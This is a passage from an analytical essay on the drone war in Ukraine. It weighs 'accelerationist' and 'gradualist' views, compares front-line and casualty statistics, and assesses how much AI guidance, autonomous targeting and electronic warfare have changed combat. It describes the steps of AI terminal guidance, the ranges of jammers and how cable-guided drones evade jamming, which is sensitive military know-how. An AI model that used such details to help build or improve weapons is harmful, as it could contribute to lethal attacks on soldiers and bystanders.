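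Carter uses the tank as his model. Britain first used it in 1916, mostly as moving cover for infantry. The Allies only learned to combine it with infantry, artillery, engineers, aircraft and basic radio in 1918, which helped them win the war. His other example comes from his own career. In the early 1970s a British general estimated that his division in West Germany might hold out for about five days against a first Soviet attack. NATO spent the next decade developing a response, which became known as AirLand Battle. Aircraft and long-range artillery would destroy the second wave of Soviet forces before it arrived, while junior commanders used their initiative against the first. New tanks and jets made this possible, but Carter thinks the change in doctrine, training and culture mattered more.

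These examples show that doctrine lags behind equipment, but by very different amounts. Armies fighting a world war took two years to learn how to use the tank. NATO, at peace, spent more than a decade developing AirLand Battle and never tested it against the enemy it was meant for. Gradualists who expect change to take decades can cite the second case, but the first is closer to Ukraine's situation.

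Carter distinguishes cheap quadcopters, most of which do one job until they crash, from "software-defined" weapons, which engineers can keep updating and which might one day coordinate their own attacks. He thinks the software-defined weapons may have a great deal of unused potential and wants NATO to buy them in quantity now so that soldiers can find out. His scepticism is limited to what the war has shown so far, and he does not forecast how long these weapons will take to reach their potential.

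Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, go further and treat the dominance of drones as a symptom of bad armies. In 2025 they had called drones the forefront of a military revolution, but they changed their minds within a year. They compare drones to medieval cavalry. Historians once credited the rise of cavalry to the stirrup, which let a rider fight from a stable seat. Many now argue that mounted knights prevailed because the Roman state, which had trained and paid disciplined infantry, had collapsed. When the Swiss raised disciplined infantry again, it beat cavalry without any important new weapon. Similarly, Salinas and LeVay argue, drones dominate in Ukraine because Russia could not combine tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft in 2022 and settled into fixed positions where drones could hunt its soldiers. They argue that an army able to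 move fast would overrun the drone crews and their launch sites.

The order of events partly supports the gradualists. Russia's armoured columns failed outside Kyiv in early 2022, before FPV drones were in use, and the front hardened in 2023, when Ukraine was making a small fraction of the drones it makes now. Drones therefore cannot have created the stalemate, although they may be sustaining it today. A harder problem for the gradualists is that Ukraine's army also failed to break through, even with Western equipment. They can reply that its attacking brigades were inexperienced and short of air support. But if each army's failure is put down to its own weaknesses, the explanation is difficult to test, because this is the only large drone war so far. Salinas and LeVay acknowledge this when they note that no two large forces have yet met on the move, before either could dig in, with drones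 overhead.

### Glide bombs and the weapons that drones depend on

Accelerationists often cite the share of casualties that drones cause, probably 70 to 80 per cent. One gradualist reply is that the weapon causing the most casualties is not necessarily the one that takes ground. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the London defence institute RUSI, makes this case in *America's Drone Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, December 2025). He accepts that small drones cause most of the daily losses among soldiers and vehicles on the move. But he writes that they are "arguably not what has prevented Ukrainian forces from holding key positions" in 2024 and 2025, and blames glide bombs instead.

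A glide bomb is an aircraft bomb with wings and a guidance kit, so the jet that drops it can stay far from the target. Russian Su-34s drop hundreds a week from more than 40 miles behind the front, where Ukraine has no effective way of intercepting the jets. Each bomb weighs between 500 and 3,000 kilograms, while an FPV drone carries up to about 1.5 kilograms. A glide bomb can destroy a deep bunker whose occupants could survive many small drones. Bronk cites Chasiv Yar, a fortified hilltop town in Donetsk region, as an example.

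Chasiv Yar also shows the limits of his argument. Russia spent nearly two years attacking the town and advanced about 10 kilometres, using small groups of infantry. Glide bombs help explain why strong positions eventually fall, but they did not make them fall quickly and have not kept Russia advancing since. According to RUSI's *How glide bombs will shape the future of the war in Ukraine* (2026), the bombs still threatened virtually every Ukrainian artillery position near the front in July 2026, but the Russian advance had almost stopped by then.

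RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* accepts that drones now cause most Russian losses, but notes that they attack an army already hemmed in by minefields and forced to scatter by artillery, guided rockets and cruise missiles. A soldier who crosses a field alone because a group would draw shellfire, and is then killed by a drone, counts as a drone casualty even though artillery contributed to the death. If an army gave up its artillery to buy drones, enemy troops could bunch together again, and the same drones might face a very different target.

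Neither side in Ukraine controls the sky above the reach of small drones. Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) points out that Russia has only a few hundred modern combat aircraft and flies each one far less often than Western air forces did over Iraq and Yugoslavia. Bronk adds that a war between America and China would depend on aircraft, ships and long-range missiles across thousands of miles of ocean, where a drone with a range of 15 miles is of little use. China, which has the world's largest drone industry, is spending heavily on crewed jets and large warships. That spending is good evidence that Chinese planners do not think small drones have replaced those weapons. It is weaker evidence about the fighting on land, where Bronk himself says that small drones have fundamentally changed infantry combat.

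### How far the front has moved

The gradualists' most visible evidence is the movement of the front line. *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in January 2026, gives annual totals for Russian gains. For the months since, the main source is the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), which tracks the front daily. Its figures appear in Euromaidan Press' *Russian advance is slowing*, and AFP's calculations from its data appear in Arab News.

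| Period | Russian gains in Ukraine | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five weeks of 2022 invasion | about 115,000 km² | about 3,300 km² | CSIS |
| 2024 | 3,604 km² | 9.8 km² | CSIS |
| 2025 | 4,831 km² | 13.2 km² | CSIS |
| Six months to March 2026 | about 1,900 km² | 10.7 km² | Euromaidan Press |
| May to November 2026 | about 70 km² | 0.3 km² | Arab News |

Ukraine had retaken about 75,000 square kilometres by November 2022, and in 2023 neither side broke through. Russia's gains in 2024 and 2025 together came to less than 1.5 per cent of Ukraine.

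The front hardly moved in November 2026 by any of the following counts, though analysts disagree about which side gained ground. According to Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026), ISW found that Russia seized or consolidated 196.5 square kilometres and Ukraine liberated or cleared 214.2, yet gave Russia a net gain of 19.9. The figures do not subtract neatly, probably because Ukraine also cleared ground that Russian soldiers had slipped into without controlling. Костенко's *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (2026) reports a net Ukrainian gain of 88 square kilometres, and Jomini of the West's *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (2026) counts a sixth straight weekly Russian loss of territory at the end of the month.

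CSIS also calculates that Russian forces advanced on Pokrovsk, in Donetsk region, at about 70 metres a day between February 2024 and January 2026. The rate was 23 metres a day towards Kupiansk and 15 at Chasiv Yar. French and British troops averaged 80 metres a day on the Somme in 1916, according to CSIS's *Russia's Battlefield Woes in Ukraine*. The Kyiv Post reports a figure of about 410 metres a day for American troops at Belleau Wood in 1918. CSIS adds that the Red Army reached Berlin 1,394 days after the German invasion, while Russia had barely reached Pokrovsk after the same number of days in Ukraine.

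The comparison with the Somme is a little selective. In the south, Russia advanced 18.5 kilometres towards Huliaipole in two months at the end of 2025. That is 297 metres a day, much faster than the advance on the Somme. CSIS reports this figure too, but its headline range of 15 to 70 metres a day excludes it.

The front's slow pace does not show what is causing it. CSIS lists trenches, mines and anti-tank obstacles alongside artillery and drones. Zagorodnyuk would accept that list and still see a revolution that favours the defender. The slow front is therefore evidence against promises that AI would bring quick victories, but it does not settle whether new technology has changed how armies fight.

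Casualty and territorial figures support the gradualists' claim that the war has become a contest of endurance. CSIS estimates that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties by the end of 2025, and Ukraine 500,000 to 600,000. Russian losses then rose while Russia's territorial gains shrank. Ukraine's General Staff claimed 68,104 Russians killed or seriously wounded in November 2026, the highest monthly figure of the war. ISW divides this by Russia's net gain and gets about 3,424 casualties per square kilometre. Dividing by all the ground Russia seized that month, without subtracting the ground it lost, gives about 350, so the higher figure depends heavily on the use of net gain.

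Russia had far more men than Ukraine in 2026 but did not keep advancing, which is hard to explain if numbers alone decide wars. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, three former Pentagon officials, credit drones for the change. They report that Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days in February, and attribute this largely to the greater scale of Ukraine's drone operations. They also describe strikes 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front that made some Russian supply roads unusable.

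An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* sees the same improvement but gives drones less of the credit. The analyst says Russian combat units are wearing out and can attack only intermittently, while Ukraine is combining its drones, infantry and artillery better than before. Biddle would have predicted something close to this, and the wearing out of Russian units is also attrition. This explanation overlaps with the one that gives drones more credit, since using drones better is part of combining them with other weapons. But the gains came after Ukraine had been flying huge numbers of drones for more than a year, which suggests that numbers alone were not enough.

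### Biddle's claims after three years of drones

The claim of a steady artillery trend has held up worst. Biddle wrote in 2023 that artillery had inflicted more casualties than any other weapon in major wars since 1914. In The Reset's *Drone Wars*, the British politician Tom Tugendhat writes that artillery caused 90 per cent of casualties in Ukraine that summer and that drones caused 70 to 80 per cent eighteen months later, a change he calls "a rupture". Even if both figures are rough, drones replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties in less than two years, and a rise of 0.05 casualties a year gave no reason to expect that.

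Biddle's method holds up better than his trend line when applied to drones. Ukraine's defence ministry credited drones with killing or seriously wounding 33,988 Russians in March 2026. If Ukraine was using FPV drones at its average 2025 production rate, about 12,000 a day, that makes nine casualties per hundred drones. If it was using 49,000 a day, as the ministry's count of targets implies assuming one drone in ten succeeds, the figure falls to about two. Biddle's estimate for artillery was eight per hundred shells. Drones are therefore probably no deadlier per munition than shells were, as Biddle would expect when the targets are a few soldiers hiding far apart.

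At the prices Smith cites, $500 for a drone and $4,000 for a shell, each casualty would cost about $5,500 to $22,000 in drones, against $50,000 in shells. Although these figures leave out crews, guns and the older weapons that drones need to keep the enemy scattered, they suggest that the big change has been in how much accurate fire an army can afford. This fits the accelerationists' idea of precise mass, but it also makes the outcome depend on who can build more, which is what the gradualists emphasize.

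Dispersal and cover still save lives, as Biddle said they would, but they have become so extreme that armies struggle to do anything else. Loss rates don't show this because they don't measure what an army has stopped attempting. In November 2026 Russia tried to use the autumn weather to rush armoured vehicles through the kill zone. According to OBOZ.UA's *У листопаді армія Путіна зазнала рекордних втрат* (2026), ISW found that even these persistent attacks brought no larger gains.

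Ukraine's thrust into the lightly defended Kursk region in August 2024 fits Biddle's account of why attacks succeed, since drones did not prevent a rapid advance against an unprepared defender. But by his reasoning, weakly held lines elsewhere should have broken too. Bronk describes a front of more than 600 miles that both armies hold with few soldiers, and Russia attacked it throughout 2024 and 2025 without once collapsing it. One explanation is that drones now let a thin line hold as well as a deep one, which would be a real change in how defence works. Salinas and LeVay would answer that Russia's army is too poor at manoeuvre to exploit a gap. Nobody can tell the two explanations apart while Russia's army is the only one attacking such lines on a large scale.

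## How much of the change on the battlefield is due to AI

Like the casualty counts, Ukraine's figures for strikes do not separate AI-guided drones from other drones. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said that drones made 95 per cent of strikes on the battlefield (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). It is easier to judge what AI adds by looking at each step of a strike. An army has to detect a target, identify it, decide to attack it, fly a weapon there, hit it and check the result, and software does much more of the work in some of these steps than in others.

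### Detecting, identifying and deciding

Ukraine does much of its detection through Delta, the armed forces' shared digital map. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, describes it most fully. Delta takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day and shows enemy positions and movements on a map that almost every unit commander can open on a phone or tablet.

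Most of that is ordinary networking. AI is used where there is more material than people can look at. Delta's video service, VEZHA, carries live drone footage, and several operators can watch one stream and together log what they see. Algorithms rank the streams so that footage of fighting or many vehicles appears before footage of empty fields. A slower analysis is run only on the most difficult footage, such as video shot from high up, because it uses so much computing power. At the time of the CSIS study, people still did most of the classifying and logging.

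Software has probably taken over more of this work since then. In August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that AI was saving analysts up to 90 per cent of the time they spent searching photographs and video for signs of the enemy. That is a best case, and the ministry did not explain how it measured the saving. The founder of Griselda, a system that transcribes and sorts intercepted Russian calls and soldiers' group chats, told CSIS that it removes 99 per cent of the labour. Savings on that scale matter to a country short of people, but they mostly speed up work that analysts already did by hand.

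Zvook, a network of listening stations that cost about $500 each, comes closer to giving Ukraine a new ability. Its software distinguishes the sound of drones and missiles from that of cars and birds, and detections usually appear in Delta within 12 seconds. Ukraine can therefore keep many radars off until they are needed, which hides them from Russian attack.

Target-recognition software can also help identify what a camera has found. It picks out an object in the picture, classifies it as, say, a truck or a person, and follows it from frame to frame. CSIS reported that the range at which drones could do this had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. But the software cannot distinguish a Russian T-72 from a Ukrainian one, so an officer who knows where his own side's tanks are must still check.

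Ukraine leaves the decision step to people on principle, and its defence ministry repeated this rule in August 2026. RBC-Ukraine, citing an association of Ukrainian arms makers, reported in October 2026 that most combat systems still work this way.

### Flying and hitting

Terminal guidance is the most important use of AI in the attack itself. CSIS describes the sequence for VGI-9, which manufacturers called one of the most widely used systems:

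1. The pilot enters a code that unlocks the targeting function, so that a captured drone is less useful to the enemy.
2. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by hand, watching its video. If jamming breaks the connection on the way, a cruise-control mode holds height, speed and direction until the drone comes out on the other side.
3. The pilot finds the target in the picture and locks on to it.
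4. The onboard computer follows the chosen point and steers the drone down to it. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weaker part of the vehicle. If the link fails, the attack goes on.

A cut link matters much less when a drone can guide itself through the last part of its flight. The small jammers that Russian units place around valuable vehicles reach about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on to its target from 500 metres has already received its last necessary instruction when it enters the jammed area.

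The version made by The Fourth Law, Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company, uses one algorithm to track the target and another to control the flight, while a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves. A reporter watched a test for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. The pilot selected a car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car.

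Ukraine has also tested rival products against a common standard, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes. In September 2026, seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies succeeded at least twice and earned a recommendation for purchase. The technology clearly works against a vehicle at a test range, but the published rules mention no jamming, smoke or decoys, and most drones at the front in 2025 were used against soldiers on foot.

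On longer flights, software helps mainly with navigation. A drone can work out its position without satellite signals by matching roads and rivers in its camera images to stored satellite images. Ukraine's long-range drones need something like this to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. But CSIS found that the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly behind up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian refineries, was still mainly under manual control in its final approach. Its crews worked from 15- to 20-page plans that set out the mission minute by minute. By June 2026 the ministry was describing long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press (2026).

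Checking the result of a strike is still mostly human work. Units upload their video to Delta, and staff of a government innovation fund verify the hits. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* lists damage assessment among the uses of AI, but the term there covers surveys of destruction and recovery costs as well as single strikes.

### What the hit rates measure

The best-known numbers come from Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. Pilots told him that an average FPV pilot hits the target with perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of drones, and a pilot in an elite unit with up to 70 or 75 per cent. With AI guidance the rate is "80% plus". CSIS gives similar figures, but the sources do not all measure the same thing.

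| Source | Pilot alone | With AI guidance | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi, in ChinaTalk | 15–20% average, 70–75% elite | over 80% | a hit, not further defined |
| CSIS, main finding | 10–20% | 70–80% | reaching a "reasonable radius" around the target |
| CSIS, interviews with operators | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for skilled pilots | none given | a successful mission, not further defined |
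| Jajcay | 43% | none given | hitting the intended target and exploding |

Jajcay's measure is the strictest. In about one in ten of his team's sorties, the drone reached the target but its charge failed. Those failures were nearly a fifth of all the drones that reached their targets. If AI-guided drones failed to explode at that rate, Joshi's 80 per cent would fall to about 65.

A drone that explodes within a "reasonable radius" will probably hit the tank or trench but may miss the vulnerable part of it. CSIS writes that guided drones can disable a tank but can't be relied on to strike the weak point that would destroy it. A very good pilot may therefore do more damage per hit than the software.

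The hit rates for guided drones are also open to doubt because of who reported them. Joshi's rates for ordinary and elite pilots come from people who fly, but he attributes the 80 per cent for guided drones to companies and other bodies that build the guidance. CSIS also interviewed manufacturers. Neither Joshi nor CSIS describes a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. If units save guided drones for trucks and guns in open ground, some of the difference comes from the choice of target. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that The Fourth Law itself claims a hit rate two to five times higher, and the low end of that range is below both Joshi's and CSIS's figures.

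Still, guidance helps ordinary pilots a great deal by every estimate. The best pilots would gain little by Joshi's figures and a good deal by CSIS's. The largest effect of guidance may be to increase the number of people who can fly an effective attack. Joshi says soldiers can learn to use it in about 30 minutes, and CSIS says 30 minutes to a day, whereas Jajcay wrote that a good FPV pilot needs months. Joshi's and CSIS's times probably cover only the automatic mode, since in the VGI-9 sequence the pilot still has to fly several kilometres by hand and find the target.

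### The cost of a hit

The average cost of a hit is the cost of a drone divided by its chance of hitting. A $500 drone that succeeds 20 per cent of the time costs $2,500 a hit. If a $300 guidance module raises the success rate to 80 per cent, the cost falls to $1,000. That module price is on the high side. The Fourth Law sells its module from $150, which would reduce the cost to about $810 a hit.

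By the same arithmetic, a $300 guidance module saves an average crew money once it lifts their hit rate above 32 per cent, which it should do easily. An elite pilot who already hits 70 per cent of the time spends about $710 a hit without it. If the module raised that pilot's rate to 80 per cent, each hit would cost more, unless jamming had become bad enough to lower the unaided rate.

The calculation also assumes that 80 per cent of all launched drones succeed, but terminal guidance can only help a drone that gets close enough to lock on. If a third of the drones were lost before that point, to faults, weather or enemy action, and 80 per cent of the rest hit, the cost would be $1,500.

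The $1,500 saving leaves out some of the labor involved. The reconnaissance drone that found the target needs its own crew. Fitting a module to a new type of drone takes weeks of adjustment, and CSIS was told that one maker's system, ZIR, could take up to a month. Engineers must also keep collecting footage and retraining the model. But a crew that needs one or two drones per target, instead of the eight or nine that CSIS says it once needed, spends less time launching from a position that the enemy may find. For an army short of soldiers, that may be worth more than the money saved.

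### AI's share of strikes in 2026

AI-guided drones may be very effective, but they were rare in 2024. Ukraine bought 10,000 of them that year, when it made nearly two million drones of all kinds, or about one in 200. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. In August 2026, units were using more than 70 AI-based strike systems, but the ministry still described machine vision on every front-line drone as a goal.

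The ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not give a starting number or a share of all strikes. Other official counts can be used to estimate an upper limit for the share in January. Ukrainian forces hit 181,000 verified targets with drones in May, according to UNITED24 Media (2026). If they hit about as many in September and every hit used AI guidance, which is impossible, there would have been about 18,000 AI-guided hits in January. That is about 12 per cent of the 151,207 targets the ministry counted in March, the closest month to January with a published total. If the real share in September was a third, the share in January was about 4 per cent.

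These totals are a rough measure. The running count for 2026, which passed one million by August, includes more than 260,000 Russian drones that Ukrainian forces brought down, and the ministry does not say whether its AI-guided strikes include interceptions. Outsiders cannot count AI-guided strikes from published videos either, because a guided drone can have the same airframe and camera as a manual one and differ only in its software.

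Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, a mid-range strike drone from Eric Schmidt's company, in the three months to early September, and a defence source told Janes (2026) that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting. At the rate of hits in May, Ukraine would have hit about 543,000 targets in three months, so Hornets would have accounted for less than 2 per cent of the hits even if every one had hit a target.

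Counting hits may undervalue guided mid-range drones, because a fuel truck 100 kilometres behind the front is worth more than most of what an FPV drone can reach. Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI on short-range drones, which became common in 2025, was merely helpful, but that the guided mid-range drones that began hitting Russian supply convoys in spring 2026 "may prove to be a decisive development". The accelerationist case for AI is strongest here, since Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn credit the same strikes with helping to reverse Russia's momentum.

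### Drones that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. The drones carried cameras but no antenna to contact an operator. Software on one drone chose its target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy, died of their injuries.

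Hindustan Times' account relies on a *New York Times* investigation, which drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. These sources have an interest in showing Russian wrongdoing, but their evidence was physical. Two of the wrecked drones contained an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that retails from $249, so investigators could read the terrain images stored for navigation and the code that specified what the drone should attack. Bondar called the incident the first documented case of civilians killed by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

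At Zaporizhzhia, people chose only the area and the type of object to attack, whereas with terminal guidance a person would have marked one particular object. The attack shows how cheap an autonomous weapon can be, but it is poor evidence that such weapons work well, since the drone missed a stationary object.

Ukraine's own practice may be closer to this than its stated principle suggests. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them "onto Russian military targets as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). This follows the ministry's rule if an operator confirms each target over a working link, but if the link is lost, a person has approved only the area and the software picks the target. Public accounts don't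 show how often this happens.

Air defence is also becoming more automated. In November 2025 a deputy defence minister said that fully automated interceptor drones did not yet exist, though Ukraine had partly built the ability into some devices, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that by June an interceptor had shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone over Kharkiv region with 95 per cent of the process automated and a single click from the operator. Autonomy will probably spread fastest in air defence, because a Shahed in open sky is much easier to recognise than a soldier in a wood, and a mistake is less likely to kill a bystander. Azhnyuk had told the BBC that there could be thousands of automated interceptors by the end of 2026, but a single combat trial in June was far short of that.

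Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator. She cites analysts who think Russia is flying jet-powered drones by day partly to train and calibrate these systems.

### Small models and missing swarms

Azhnyuk told NPR that the AI on his drones is "very different" from the kind that runs in data centres, and compared it to a calculator. In the same interview he said that AI could make one side "10,000 times more effective". That figure is a forecast for far more capable AI, whereas his company claims a factor of two to five for the module it sells today.

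The module's main limit is its computer, which must be cheap enough to use once and light enough for a drone to carry. Ukrainian developers therefore train small models for narrow jobs, which CSIS found are also more accurate on drone footage than one large general model. Most of the parts are civilian. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems, and American firms had supplied 57 per cent of the processors.

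A narrow model also goes out of date when the war changes. In 2022 Avengers, the team that builds AI for Delta, trained its first models on footage from fixed roadside cameras, which showed Russian columns driving through northern Ukraine. Once the Russians withdrew from the north, the models were no longer much use. The team had to start again with drone video, which showed vehicles at different sizes and angles, and organise volunteers and companies to label the images. It now tests its models on images not used in training, including tanks in bushes and under anti-drone nets.

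Those images matter because both armies work hard to deceive each other, camouflaging real vehicles and putting out inflatable tanks and false gun positions. CSIS describes AI as a way to see through such tricks but also lists them among the main obstacles to automatic recognition. Both can be true, depending on how recently engineers retrained the model. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares the camera image with stored examples and adjusts the flight to match, but does not understand the situation as an operator would. It can therefore mistake a convincing dummy for a real target.

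Swarms, in which drones share information and divide the work among themselves, have lagged further behind. CSIS found only small experiments in early 2025. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that makes software to control groups of drones, has since raised $15 million on Nasdaq, and developers talk about one person giving a task to a whole group. But most attacks still involve one crew and one drone at a time.

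Jamming may partly explain the lack of drone swarms. Michael Horowitz told ChinaTalk that drones communicating with one another send signals an enemy can jam or hack, and autonomy was meant to avoid reliance on radio. He suggests that one person might instead oversee perhaps 50 weapons that each steer themselves over the last two kilometres and never communicate with one another. If he is right, the lack of swarms is weak evidence that AI has stalled, because armies may not want them yet.

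Unmanned ground robots are easily mistaken for autonomous ones. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled all the machines remotely. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* warns against reading more than remote control into the similar capture of a position in April 2026, when Russian soldiers surrendered to machines. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first quarter of 2026. This is good evidence that remotely controlled machines can replace soldiers in dangerous jobs, but it reveals little about AI.

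### The drone war without AI

The war would have looked much the same if every drone had lost its AI guidance at the end of 2025. FPV drones had become the main cause of casualties by early 2025, after a year in which one drone in 200 had AI guidance. Even on the most generous reading of the ministry's figures, AI guided no more than about one hit in eight at the start of 2026. Pilots, radios, batteries and factories made accurate fire cheap, and that fire emptied the ground between the armies and led infantry to operate in small groups. Where jamming was worst, fibre-optic cable offered an alternative to AI guidance.

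AI mattered more in intelligence analysis and navigation than in the strike itself. Without it, Ukraine would have needed many more analysts to search its video and intercepts, and fewer of its long-range drone raids would have succeeded because the drones would have struggled to navigate through jammed airspace. But Ukraine had been making drone strikes since 2022, before the AI models worked well.

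Losing AI guidance would be more serious in late 2026. Its use grew tenfold in less than a year, and it has become a large part of at least one important campaign, the mid-range strikes on Russian supply roads. Ukraine could fly some of those attacks over satellite links, as it did with its drone boats in the Black Sea, but each drone would then need a terminal, a pilot and a connection that lasted until impact. Ukraine could hardly launch 10,000 drones in three months that way without taking many pilots from the front.

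## Electronic warfare and the race of measure and countermeasure

Drone makers turned to AI guidance because jamming kept cutting the radio link between pilot and drone. Jamming was a response to drones, and since 2022 each army has repeatedly had to counter the other's countermeasures. Accelerationists and gradualists agree that this cycle moves quickly but disagree about whether either army gains from it.

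### From radio to cable

In 2023 most FPV pilots sent their commands on one of two radio bands, near 868 and 915 megahertz. A jammer transmits noise on the pilot's band so that the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the commands. Russia's first jammers against small drones were mounted on trucks and weighed several tonnes. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how, during 2023, jammers shrank to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that soldiers could carry, and listening units identified the drones' frequencies so that the jammers could target them.

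Drone crews responded by changing frequency. Molloy, who interviewed 38 people for her Australian Army study, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers, found that by 2025 FPV drones were operating at frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A crew needs little more than a different circuit board to make the change, but the defender needs many more jammers to cover the wider range, and coverage along the front still has gaps. Crews also switched from analogue video, which anyone could watch by tuning a receiver to the right frequency, to digital links that hop between frequencies.

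A drone guided by fibre-optic cable doesn't use a radio link, so it can't be jammed and listening units have no signal to detect. A Ukrainian company built one in 2022, but its maker told Molloy that 500 metres of cable then cost $1,000, twice what Jajcay's team spent on a whole sortie. On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, documented Russian attack drones guided by cable. Ukrainians reproduced the design within a week.

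Mass-producing it took much longer. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Russia ramped up production from November 2024, while Ukraine struggled to scale up a technology it had been testing for two years. In September 2025, The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) still gave cable-guided drones as an example of Russia overtaking Ukraine. Ukraine therefore had the idea first and copied the Russian version in a week, but then stayed behind in numbers for at least ten months.

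The cable has drawbacks besides its price. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly slowly to keep it from snagging, and Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. Around Pokrovsk, used fibre lay so thickly that it wound round the running gear of vehicles and stopped them within 100 metres.

Crews accept this because a cable-guided drone can fly down a stairwell into a basement, where radio does not reach, or land beside a road and wait for a truck. One of Molloy's interviewees said crews often send one drone ahead to destroy a jamming station before the others follow. Cable-guided drones suit this job because jammers cannot stop them. Their usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50.

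Soldiers can stop such a drone only by physical means. Another interviewee described huge demand for hunting shotguns, because a rifleman has almost no chance of hitting a small object 300 metres away moving at 60 kilometres an hour. Horowitz and colleagues report that Ukrainian forces hang nets to catch drones near important supply roads, and increasingly move at night, in bad weather or under trees. These defences are cheap, but they slow an army down.

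Machine vision, the other way to get around jamming, spread over the same months. Ukraine was buying AI-guided drones in 2024, and The Strategist reports that machine-vision cameras appeared on some Russian drones late that year, so neither side had the technology to itself for long.

### Interceptor drones and jet engines

The contest over Russia's Shahed attack drones has moved more slowly. When Russia first launched these Iranian-designed aircraft in autumn 2022, Ukraine had few ways to stop them, according to The Pioneer's *How Ukraine’s front line became a laboratory for drone innovation*. An American Patriot missile could shoot one down, but Just Security puts its price at more than $3 million, compared with about $2,500 for a Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone.

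Moskalenko, in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, explains how crews use such interceptors. A radar team spots the Shahed and a second crew launches a drone towards it. The pilot then has to find the Shahed on camera, close in from behind, and either ram it or detonate the drone beside it. Radar can only guide the pilot to the right area, so fog, rain or low cloud can prevent an interception.

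Ukrainian soldiers first destroyed a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone in February 2024, according to Molloy, and manufacturers built 100,000 interceptors in 2025. Moskalenko, an analyst at the Ukrainian military charity Come Back Alive, writes that Ukraine eventually stopped 90 to 95 per cent of ordinary Shaheds. Missiles, guns and jammers had been bringing many down since 2022, but Ukraine took about three and a half years to field a cheap countermeasure in large numbers.

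Russia responded by fitting the Shahed with a jet engine. The older Shahed flies at up to 200 km/h, so an interceptor needs to be only slightly faster. Moskalenko puts the jet version's top speed above 800 km/h and estimates that an interceptor must reach at least 450 km/h to catch one even when it turns or slows to save fuel. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones*, an analysis for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty, that Russia launched about 350 of the jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. They blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate this.

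Nearly half of Russia's jet-powered drones got through in early summer, according to Muchitsch's *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (2026). By late November Ukraine had regained much of its earlier success rate against them. Its General Staff claimed to have stopped 871 of the 1,126 jet-powered drones that Russia launched between 22 and 28 November, or 77.4 per cent, and 91 per cent of the slower types, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Those figures imply that roughly 325 drones got through that week, nearly four in five of them jet-powered. Aircraft and missiles also shoot down jet-powered drones, so the recovery does not prove that cheap interceptors have caught up.

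### How long a cycle lasts

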